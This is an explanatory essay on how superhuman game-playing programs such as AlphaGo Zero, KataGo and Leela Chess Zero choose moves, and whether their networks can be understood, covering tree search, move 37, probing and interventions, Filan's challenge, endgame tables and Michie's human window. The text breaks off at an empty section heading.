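# Can superhuman game-playing networks be understood, and how much understanding is enough?

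## How AlphaGo and its successors choose a move

AlphaGo is a program built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. It plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and programmers elsewhere have built open-source programs on the same design, notably KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. These programs are superhuman, meaning they play better than the best human players.

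Each program is built around a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process sets the coefficients in that arithmetic, called weights. Anyone who has the program can print out every weight, but nobody can tell from the printout why the program played a particular move. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside such networks to try to explain these moves.

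### Policy, value and search

The network takes in a position and returns a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the game's result. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero. Its input is a stack of 17 grids that record where the stones are now, where they were over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it is. Its policy has 362 entries, one for each intersection and one for passing. Its value is a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (the player to move will win).

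The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. It does something more laborious first, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, or just "search" from here on. The search explores possible continuations in a few hundred or a few thousand passes, which programmers call simulations. Each simulation starts at the position on the board and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that new position once. Its policy supplies starting probabilities for the moves available there, and its value travels back up the line, where the program averages it into the record of every move along the way. (The words "Monte Carlo" come from older programs that judged a position by playing it out to the end with quick, partly random moves. The AlphaGo of 2016 still did some of this. AlphaGo Zero does not.)

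At every position along the line, the program has to pick which move to follow. It picks the move *a* with the highest score under this rule:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here *s* is the position, Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move *a*, P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gave the move, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N(s) is the total over all moves. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. So the score is an average result plus a bonus, which is large for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

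Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run 100 simulations through it, and *c* is 1. The numbers are invented.

| Move | Policy P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.64 × 10 / 80 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.08 | 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | **0.23** |
| C | 0.06 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.06 × 10 / 3 = 0.20 | 0.15 |

The next simulation follows B, even though A has both the better average and the higher probability, because the search has looked at B much less. Suppose this simulation reaches a bad position, which the network values at −0.92 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average drops from 0.08 to 0.03 and its visits rise to 20. B's score is now about 0.174 and A's is about 0.180, so the simulation after that follows A.

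If move C's two visits had averaged +0.05 instead of −0.05, it would have scored 0.25, higher than both other moves. A low probability from the policy makes the search slow to try a move, but good results can outweigh it.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits, here A. The visit count is more reliable than the average, since a move can have a misleadingly high average after only two or three visits. During training, the program sometimes picks a move at random instead, with probability proportional to its visits, so that its games vary.

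### From human games to self-play

The first AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights according to the results of its own games. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. As Google DeepMind (2017) put it in the announcement, the program "becomes its own teacher", and the way this works follows directly from the search. The network begins with random weights. It plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For each position the program stores the proportion of visits that each move received, π, and, once the game is over, the winner, *z*. Training then adjusts the weights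 θ to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error of the value *v*. The second shrinks as the policy *p* comes closer to the visit proportions, and the third penalises large weights. In the example above, the policy gave the three moves 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06, while the search divided its hundred visits among them in the proportions 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. Training on that position would push the policy towards those proportions. The next search would then start with roughly the policy that this one ended with, and a search that starts with a better policy finds better moves. The method depends on repeating this step. In each round the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and a new network replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game trial.

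After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human data and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

One comparison in the paper suggests that these programs may be hard to understand in human terms. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design only to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of moves in professional games, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught network played much better when each was combined with a search. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders, capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

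*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Chess programs were already superhuman, but they depended on years of hand-tuning specific to chess. AlphaZero started from the rules alone. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, it mastered chess in hours and beat Stockfish, then among the best specialised chess programs. Hassabis runs DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, so this is not an independent account.

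The published ratings of DeepMind's programs date from 2017, but the strength of open programs can still be observed. Leela Chess Zero, an open recreation of AlphaZero, is one of the two or three strongest chess engines. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, and that Leela with such networks won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition between programs. In one of them, a 32-engine knockout, it beat Stockfish in the final. The paper still describes Stockfish as the engine that people generally consider strongest, and a few tournament wins don't establish which engine is stronger. KataGo holds a similar place in Go. With search it is superhuman, and players use it to judge their own games, although amateurs have found ways to beat programs of this class.

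### The network alone and the full system

All of these results come from the full system, which combines the network with search. The network alone is a much weaker player, and the AlphaGo Zero paper reports the size of the difference.

Elo ratings place players on a common scale according to their results against one another. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament at five seconds per move and entered AlphaGo Zero's network without search. On each turn, the network played the move it gave the highest probability.

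| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, full system | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, full system | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol), full system | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui), full system | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 rating points. Taken literally, the rating formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. The order of the table is not in doubt, but nobody could check a figure like that by playing, and ratings this far apart depend on chains of games between programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play, because without them the ratings came out unrealistically high.

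The term "superhuman" applies to the full system, and these figures give no reason to extend it to the network alone. The network is certainly a strong player, with a rating close to that of AlphaGo Fan, which beat a European champion. But Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo Lee, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points and would put him near 3,500, well above the network alone. Five games are too few to give a reliable rating, so the network may have been somewhat better or worse relative to the best humans than this suggests.

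Chess networks have improved a good deal since then, and the distinction still holds. Monroe and colleagues tested a 191-million-parameter Leela network without its search. It rated 2,374 when it played the policy's top move, and 2,466 when it tried each legal move and chose the one that led to the best value, which amounts to looking one move ahead. The researchers anchored their scale to the rating an earlier paper gave a different network, so these numbers can't be compared with the Go ratings or with human players' ratings.

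The distinction between the network and the search matters because most interpretability work studies the network alone. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) call AlphaZero superhuman when the network is paired with tree search, then look for human chess concepts in the network by itself. This is sensible because the search is a short program that people wrote, and its steps can be logged and read, whereas the network lacks an explanation. Training also moves some of what the search discovers into the network's weights. Even so, a perfect account of the network's response to one position would not explain the full system's move there, since that move also depends on the network's response to hundreds or thousands of other positions.

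### Move 37

The most famous move in computer Go shows the difference. AlphaGo played it as Black on 10 March 2016, at move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, which means a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but players normally make them closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take a large strip of territory underneath.

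Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating live, thought the move was a transmission error, according to a spectator's account in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that week that others watching suspected a glitch in the program. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but he said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" (quoted on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page).

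In its own account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. The figure describes human play, not AlphaGo's evaluation of the move. The policy network was first trained to predict expert moves, so one would expect it to produce a number roughly that low. If the search used that number as its P, the rule above gives the move almost no bonus. With *c* at 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 earns a bonus of 0.1 only after a million simulations. Whatever the exact settings were, AlphaGo would play a move with so little support from the policy only if the simulations that tried it returned good values. Knowing why the policy rated move 37 as unlikely therefore wouldn't explain why AlphaGo played it.

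The move's quality is less clear than its fame suggests. Hassabis calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. On the day of the game, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf gave a more local reason in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). AlphaGo had played a strange-looking probe at move 15 and added to it at move 29, and Kierulf thought the shoulder hit made sense of both moves by making the whole group of stones work. KataGo's later analysis supports the shoulder hit, though KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

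A commenter in the forum thread *what was so great about move 37* ran the game through KataGo and objected that the move "didn't shift the probability of victory". This is a fair objection to calling the move decisive, but it doesn't show that the move was ordinary. A strong program's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so the best available move should barely change it, and only mistakes should change it much. Most likely, move 37 was an excellent move that human experts would hardly have considered, but it did not decide the game by itself.

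It did change how people played. The following year, the professional Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that, after AlphaGo, "no move is impossible to play anymore".

### What remains unknown, and three tools for studying it

Very little about these systems is hidden. The rules of Go fit on a page, and DeepMind published the training procedure. The code and weights for KataGo and Leela Chess Zero are also public. The published design of the larger AlphaGo Zero network is detailed enough to calculate its size. It has 78 main layers of 589,824 weights each, or about 46 million in total. Evaluating a single position takes about 17 billion multiplications, all of which someone with the files could repeat.

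Someone with a complete log of the search could also explain that AlphaGo played move 37 because the search visited it most often, and that this happened because the positions that followed from it received high values. But to explain the values themselves, the log contains only the arithmetic that produced them, and nobody knows how to turn that arithmetic into reasons that a Go player could check, dispute or learn from.

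**Activations** are the numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given position. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every position. In AlphaGo Zero, each main layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 361 intersections, or 92,416, and passes them to the next layer. If the network works out anything about a position on the way to its policy and value, such as which stones are in danger, the result must be somewhere in these numbers. The numbers are unlabeled, and there is no reason to expect each one to stand for a single idea.

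A **linear probe** is a simple model that predicts a particular fact about a position from the network's activations. Researchers label many positions, for instance by whether a chess player's king is in check, then run them through the network and record the activations at one layer. They fit one coefficient for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and test the probe on positions that were not used to fit it. If it predicts those labels well, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. The information may have been just as readable in the input, so McGrath and colleagues also compared their probes with probes on the raw board. If the activations give better predictions than the board, that indicates that the network has computed something. They note that probing measures correlation and not causation, so it does not show whether the network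 uses what it has computed.

An **intervention** tests whether the network uses a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the network on a position and records the policy and value, then runs it again but overwrites some of the activations partway through, perhaps with zeros or with activations from a different position, so that the later layers work from the altered numbers. If the probability of a move falls sharply, the output depended on what the researcher changed. If nothing happens, the network may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A large effect can also mislead, because crude changes can produce activations that no real position would cause, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the idea under test. Researchers therefore compare the change they are testing with others of similar size, and check whether the output shifts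 in the specific way their explanation predicts.

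## What it could mean to understand a game-playing network

With probes and interventions, researchers can establish facts about a network one at a time. How many such facts would add up to understanding the network depends on what one means by the word, and people who discuss these programs use it for at least five different abilities:

- explaining one move, as people wanted someone to do for move 37
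- stating what the network knows about the game, for instance which groups of stones are safe and why
- describing its algorithm, meaning the steps that lead from a position to a policy and a value, in terms larger than single multiplications
- predicting what it will do in situations that nobody has tried
- rebuilding it, meaning writing a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights

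A person can have some of these without the others. The network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted more than half of professional moves, but nobody learned from it why professionals play them. Predicting a network is even easier, because a copy of its files will reproduce its policy. People can also rebuild a network without being able to explain it. The programmers of Leela Chess Zero followed DeepMind's published method and trained their own weights, but their program's moves were as mysterious as AlphaZero's. Kierulf's account of move 37 gives a reason for one move, but a reader couldn't use it to predict AlphaGo's next move or work out how the program calculates.

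Kierulf's reason may also differ from AlphaGo's. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network does, and a plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. *Interpretability*, Been Kim's slides for a machine learning summer school (2021), gives an example from image recognition. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and people read them as showing the evidence the network used to identify, say, a bird. When Kim and several colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, its answers became garbage, but most of the methods they tested still produced similar maps. A map that looks much the same after the training is erased can't be a good guide to what the network had learned. Go commentary carries the same risk, because a strong player can think of a good reason for almost any strong move.

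### Filan's challenge

In *Challenge*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, Daniel Filan (2021) set the target of knowing literally everything that the best Go program knows about Go, which covers nearly all of these abilities. The program had to be the current best that the challenger could get, which for the public was KataGo. Filan also offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that was the best at some point after he wrote. Challengers could build their own, more readable program, as long as it was the strongest. Filan wanted a concrete exercise that would teach people how to understand much more capable AI systems. He thought Go suited this because Go programs plan, so finding detectors for visual patterns would not be enough.

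He said a successful challenger should be able to do two things. The first is to say how the program would respond to mimic Go without playing the game to find out, and more generally to know how it will respond to new counter-strategies. In mimic Go, a player answers each move by playing at the point directly opposite, through the centre of the board, and the opponent has to find a good moment to break the symmetry. The second is to write a program from scratch that plays just like the original, "without copying over all the numbers".

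Taken literally, the second test requires more than understanding could provide. Donald Hobson, who commented on the post, imagined another team building a system like AlphaGo with a different random seed, slightly different layers and different training games. It would play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. Some of the original program's choices depend on its seed, which may be an arbitrary number such as a programmer's birthday and can't be worked out from the principles of Go. But if any equally strong program could pass, the test would require no understanding, because someone could pass it by training a new network. A sensible version would let the new program differ only where the original's choice was arbitrary, but applying it would require already knowing which choices had reasons behind them. Filan said he would be happy with an inexact description of the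 program's responses if it captured all the relevant details, but someone would still have to decide which details are relevant.

### What "know" and "fully" mean

Many of the replies objected to the word "know". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compared the task to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of propositions, which he thought wildly unmanageable. Another commenter pointed out that when a program learns from a game it lost, the only trace may be a slightly different weight, which is hard to describe as a fact about Go. Filan replied that he meant propositional knowledge, the kind one can put into a sentence. Some of what Go programs compute fits that description. A commenter called gjm was confident that the best programs know who is likely to win in many typical positions, and whether a given move kills a given group.

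Human experts would also struggle to state everything they know. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, spent years trying to get experts' knowledge into computers. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), he reported that his Edinburgh laboratory had tested how much of a skill experts could put into words. The proportion fell "surprisingly soon" as the skill became more complex. If a Go professional can't list everything she knows, the lack of such a list for KataGo doesn't by itself make KataGo stranger than she is.

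What a program knows can also change as it runs. A commenter suggested that the best Go program might be one that starts out knowing nothing, trains a network for a million years, and then plays. Filan replied that such a program's knowledge grows as it computes. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of every program that uses search. After a thousand simulations, the full system may have found that a group of stones will die, even though the network alone rated it as safe. Anyone who wants to learn everything such a program knows must first decide whether that includes what the search finds.

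One commenter proposed dropping "know" and grading people on their predictions of the program's moves, using the Brier score. For a yes-or-no forecast, this is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to a move that KataGo then plays scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The score would measure progress, whereas Filan's challenge can only be passed or failed. But a second copy of KataGo would score 0, as would someone patiently tracing through its code, so the commenter had to add a list of prohibitions, and even with these the score measures only prediction.

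"Full understanding" is just as hard to define, even for tiny programs. Hobson's example was the routine a computer uses to find a square root. One common method starts with a guess *x* at the root of a number *a*, and repeatedly replaces *x* with the average of *x* and *a*/*x*. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216 and 1.41421356, the last of which is correct to eight decimal places. Hobson asked how much more one has to know to understand this fully. Does one need a proof that the method converges, and how fast, or is it enough to know that five rounds work in practice? Does one need to know how the computer stores fractions, picks the first guess, and rounds? Does one need to be able to give the last binary digit of the answer? Most programmers would say they understood the routine well before they could answer all of these questions. Filan agreed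 that the phrase had no clear meaning, and said that finding a satisfactory definition was part of what he had in mind.

Full understanding of a game-playing network can mean an account from which one could recover all of the network's knowledge or behavior. Partial understanding is then a faithful account of some of it. These definitions leave open what form the account should take and whether one person has to be able to hold it in mind.

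Nisan, another commenter, thought that no person could, and proposed knowing in a "lazy" sense instead. (In programming, a lazy computation waits until somebody needs the result.) This would require only a system that can correctly explain, on request, any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a second version, a written account of everything the program knows. The account could be gigantic, as long as people could read each part of it.

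Christiano's lazy reading deals with the quantity of knowledge, but the user still has to know what to ask. One commenter noted that a professional would probably find a gigantic transcript of KataGo's knowledge unusable. Nisan suggested a more demanding test, whether someone could compress what the program knows into a one-year course for professionals. The two tests give different results for chess endgame tables, which Christiano thought reasonably straightforward to understand in the lazy sense.

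### A perfect player that explains nothing

An endgame table, or tablebase, covers every position that can arise with a particular set of chess pieces. Programmers build it backwards. They first mark the checkmate positions as won. Then they mark every position from which the winning side can move to a marked one, and every position in which all of the defender's moves lead to marked ones. They repeat this until they find no new positions to mark, and any position still unmarked is not a win. The finished table gives perfect play by look-up. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, mention a table published in 1977 for king and pawn against king, which has 98,304 entries.

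In the same year, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a larger table to a conference in Toronto. It covered king and queen against king and rook, an ending with about four million positions. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) explains that Thompson used a table because nobody had a complete set of rules for playing this ending. The side with the queen can win from almost any starting position, and chess masters could normally do so against human opponents. At Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried repeatedly to beat the table's defence and failed. In Michie's account, which van Emden and Vellino quote, they then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but neither Thompson nor his program could provide them.

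The table would pass most tests of understanding. Anyone can predict its behaviour by looking up the position, and its algorithm is that look-up. A programmer can rebuild it from the rules of chess without seeing the original. It can also be used to answer every question of the form "who wins here?", which is why Christiano's lazy reading fits it well. But the only reason for a move that can be found in the table is that the move works, and each of its four million entries applies to only one position and its mirror images. No entry contains anything like "drive the king to the edge first", which is the kind of thing Berliner and Day were hoping for.

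John Roycroft, a British authority on chess endgames, made a much longer attempt in the 1980s with another of Thompson's databases, for two bishops against a knight. Chess theorists had considered many of these positions draws until the computer showed that the bishops usually win. Roycroft could look up the correct result of any position he liked, but he still did not master the ending. His experience suggests that knowing the correct result for every position may not be enough for even a specialist to learn to play an ending well, though one person's failure with one ending doesn't prove that nobody could master it.

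More generally, a complete description can be too detailed to be useful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a good theory of neural networks should not try to describe everything, because a map at full resolution would be the size of the world and of little use. An endgame table has the same problem. They want a theory of how networks learn, mostly in terms of coarse averages, which wouldn't explain a particular move either, but their point about detail applies to any account of a Go network.

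### Minimax and the human window

Minimax is a perfect player with the opposite problem. It assigns a value V to each position as follows:

V(s) = the result of the game, if *s* is a final position

V(s) = the highest V among the positions one move away, if White is to move

V(s) = the lowest V among the positions one move away, if Black is to move

White then picks the move that leads to the highest value, and Black the move that leads to the lowest. This describes a perfect chess player completely, and a student could program it in an afternoon. Yet nobody knows which first moves it would consider best, because the calculation would have to run through far more positions than any computer can visit. So one can describe an algorithm, and even rebuild it, without being able to say what it will do. (Some people think that this is true of every strong Go program.)

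Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, discussed intelligibility to the user as a requirement for machine learning, alongside accuracy and speed. As van Emden and Vellino set out his idea, a program is human-intelligible if a person can understand how it achieves its goal, and human-executable if a person could carry it out. Minimax is intelligible but not executable, because human short-term memory can hold only a few layers of moves and countermoves. A lookup table is executable, because a person could print it like a telephone directory and look up each move, but it is not intelligible. Michie used the term "human window" for the region where programs are both intelligible and executable.

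Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to write a queen-against-rook program that falls inside the window. One uses rules that match recognisable types of position to moves. The other splits the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only as far as the next goal. Both could play the ending as correctly as the table and minimax programs, but an expert could follow the reasoning of only these two. Whether people can understand a player therefore depends on how it chooses its moves as well as on the moves themselves. This is why it makes sense for Filan to let challengers build a more readable program of their own.

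AlphaGo Zero's network requires too much calculation and too much memory to fall inside the window. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 540 years to do the 17 billion required for one position, and the steps would mean nothing to them. The network's main layers also hold about eleven times as many weights as Thompson's table had entries, and the weights, unlike those entries, don't mean anything on their own.

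For Michie, the window mattered in practice because people have to supervise machines. His example was a steel mill that the Dutch company Hoogovens automated in the 1970s. The computer controlled the speeds of the rollers, and human operators stood by to override it if something seemed to be going wrong. They couldn't make sense of what it was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working better than they could, and once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have. They needed to understand the controller only well enough to tell an odd-looking correct action from a fault.

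Van Emden and Vellino also offer a reason to hope that good programs will tend to be inside the window. The table uses a great deal of memory, and minimax uses a great deal of processing. Moving away from either extreme saves a lot at first and less later, so the program that uses the least memory and processing overall should lie somewhere in between, where they find the two programs that use recognisable concepts. A trained network is also a compromise, since it has far fewer weights than there are positions in Go and does far less calculation than minimax. But a network can be efficient without being readable, because it may compress the game into regularities that have no names in any human language. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that they don't know how to place neural networks on their scale.

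### When readable models stop being readable

Michie's remedy for unreadable tables was to have a computer "squeeze them down" into explanatory rules. His group used a program called ID3, which takes classified examples and produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. He cited an earlier success at the University of Illinois, where researchers gave another program that learned rules from examples 307 diagnosed cases of soybean disease, with 35 descriptive measurements for each. As Michie tells it, the resulting rules correctly diagnosed more than 99 per cent of 376 new cases. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, the plant pathologist on the team, got 83 per cent right at first and 93 per cent after he had worked hard to improve them. He then adopted the computer's rules as his own reference material. So a machine can produce rules that are more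 accurate than an expert's and that the expert can still use. But the problem was small, with 19 diseases, and specialists had chosen what to measure. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the recent board positions and the player to move, and nobody specified which properties of a position matter.

Decision trees are readable only up to a certain size. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), gives them as an example of models that are transparent by design. Kim's slides show three joke trees about the pandemic, each larger than the last. The first has four numbered end points and is easy to take in at a glance. The third has 23 numbered nodes, and Kim asks what its overall logic was and whether it relied on any one feature. Both are hard to answer, even though every question in the tree is in plain English. A tree of this size still explains single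 decisions well, because a reader can follow the path from the top, but it is much worse as a summary of what the model does in general.

Kim makes the same point about other supposedly simple models. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. One of her lists has twelve conditions for choosing between activities such as swimming and watching television, so a reader applying the twelfth has to remember that the first eleven failed. A set of three alternative reasons to go to the beach is clear, but it becomes less so when she expands it to fifteen. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, become just as hard to grasp when there are hundreds of inputs. Someone replying to Filan imagined that a Go program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict who will win. A reader could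 print the whole sum and check each term, but probably few people would feel they understood it.

For the same reason, Kim is impatient with the claim that neural networks are already transparent because anyone can read their parameters. Simon and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Kim concludes that decision trees aren't always interpretable, "depending on your goal", and argues more generally that one needs to know only enough for that goal.

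### Definitions of interpretability

Researchers have not agreed on a definition that would settle these cases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that explainable AI has no universally accepted definitions. They use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. Kim quotes two definitions of interpretability. The first, from a paper she co-wrote, is the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. The second, from 2017, is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. A large decision tree is interpretable by the second definition, because one can trace any decision through it, but it would not be by a definition that required a grasp of the overall logic. Kim advises researchers to specify what they mean each time and to test for that, and warns that we learn nothing from users merely liking an explanation.

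Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that researchers treat as representing one thing, such as a curve in an image. Features connected by weights form a circuit, the smallest part of the network that does a particular job. In their survey's formal definition, the network is a graph of nodes and weighted connections, and a circuit is a smaller graph made from some of those nodes and connections that must also capture a "coherent computational process".

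Only part of this is mathematical. Anyone can check whether a set of nodes and connections belongs to the network, but no formula determines whether a process is coherent or an algorithm human-understandable, and those are the requirements that would exclude a printout of all 46 million weights. The boundaries of mechanistic interpretability are also loose. Probing predates the term, but researchers now often count it as a mechanistic method. Simon and colleagues compare the field to biology and their own approach to deep learning to physics, which conveys the field's spirit but doesn't provide a test for when an explanation is correct or complete.

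Understanding a game-playing network is usually compared to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which means trying to recover the source code from the machine code. That reconstruction could in principle be checked against the source code a person wrote, but KataGo's weights came from training, and nobody ever wrote a readable version of what they do. Researchers who propose an algorithm for part of such a network therefore have to test it in other ways, such as using it to predict the results of interventions.

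## Arguments that superhuman play cannot be understood

In 2017, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, *Wired* published "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand", an essay by the technology writer David Weinberger that uses AlphaGo as one of its examples. In passages quoted by Clark (2017), Weinberger writes that people used to reduce the world to fit fairly simple models, whereas computers can make models as big as they need to. He calls a machine's justification for its conclusions "alien", though not therefore wrong. He adds that people since Plato have thought that knowing something includes being able to justify it, and that with these machines the task is "not just difficult or daunting but impossible".

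In a 2021 essay for Aeon, Weinberger writes that a trained model's generalisations differ from the laws and rules people use, in that people cannot always understand them and can usually apply them only by running the model. He imagines a pattern of veins in the retina that predicts arthritis only if fifty other items in the patient's record have particular values. He also writes, wrongly, that developers don't tell a Go-playing machine the rules and instead give it hundreds of thousands of boards to analyse. AlphaGo's search needs the rules to determine which moves are legal. Much of a Go program is ordinary code that people wrote and can read, so his claim about what people can never understand can apply only to the network.

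One could argue that superhuman play cannot be understood because the network has learned too much, because what it has learned is too strange, or because the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Some people who discuss Go programs also argue that nobody plays well enough to understand them.

### Too many patterns to hold

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the most careful version of the argument from size. In outline:

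1. To understand a player, a person needs a description of how it plays that is short enough to take in.
2. Play at the level of the best Go programs has no such description.
3. So nobody can understand a program that plays at that level.

They compare Go with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but, they say, needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Go needs an unknown number of rules, and their usefulness has a "heavy tail", meaning that the rules beyond the most important ones still matter a great deal. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each rule were worth half as much as the one before, the first ten would provide 99.9 per cent of the total benefit. If there were instead a million rules, with the tenth worth a tenth of the first, the hundredth a hundredth, and so on, the first ten would provide only 20 per cent and the first thousand about half.

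Part of their case for the second premise is the number of possible games, which they estimate at 10^1600 even counting only reasonable moves. But perfect play can have a short description even when the number of possible games is enormous. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A hundred heaps of a million counters allow far more than 10^1600 possible games, yet the whole winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column.

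Lillicrap and Kording's better evidence is that people have tried for a very long time to distil Go into instructional books and have largely failed. They also note that networks trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, cannot easily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions are not readable. Neither fact proves that Go has no short description, but it would be surprising if one existed and nobody had come close to finding it.

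Others also support the first premise. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that a growing number of computer scientists believe that "to understand is to compress". *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that a full list of a network's matrices should not count as an informative algorithm, because an algorithm should describe a program succinctly. It calls having a succinct algorithm a "strong" form of explainability, which allows for weaker forms. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say only that compactness has been necessary so far.

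The natural reply is that people can understand a large thing one part at a time. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped to turn networks into readable code this way. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports that Olah expected the code to be faithful but possibly gigantic, on the scale of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Probably nobody knows all of the kernel's tens of millions of lines, but a programmer fixing a fault can find and understand the relevant part. A heavy tail is much less of an obstacle to this kind of understanding, since explaining one move requires only the patterns that matter in that position.

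The reply works only if the parts make sense separately. People wrote the kernel in modules so that they could work on one without studying the rest, but nothing in AlphaGo Zero's training rewards such an arrangement. If most of what a Go network has learned resembles Weinberger's retinal pattern, one can't describe any part of it without describing fifty others. A network with a few thousand interdependent patterns might be harder to understand than one with a million separate patterns.

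Some of the detail may also be noise, such as the choices that Hobson noted depend on the random seed. Whatever differs between two equally strong networks can't be necessary for their strength, so an account of why such programs play well could leave it out. Researchers could estimate how much can be left out by training several networks from different seeds and comparing what they learn. But they could leave these details out only when explaining strong play in general, because the reason a particular network made a blunder may well lie in them.

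Supporters and opponents of the argument both appeal to the brain. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines*, suggest that the black-box problem may be temporary, because a fundamental barrier to extracting meaning from neural networks would also make it hopeless to understand our own brains. Lillicrap and Kording also compare the two, but they think that understanding what a brain has learned may be close to hopeless. They recommend that neuroscientists instead study how brains learn, by analogy with machine learning, where researchers understand the few pages of code that train a network far better than the resulting weights. The training code for a Go network explains why self-play makes it stronger, but not why it chooses a particular move, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

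Lillicrap and Kording concede that a simplified model of part of the brain, such as the part that controls eye movements, might make useful predictions. They deny only that a compact model could do everything the brain does in complicated domains. By the same argument, a short account of a Go network won't play as well as the network, but it could still be true and useful.

### Distinctions without names

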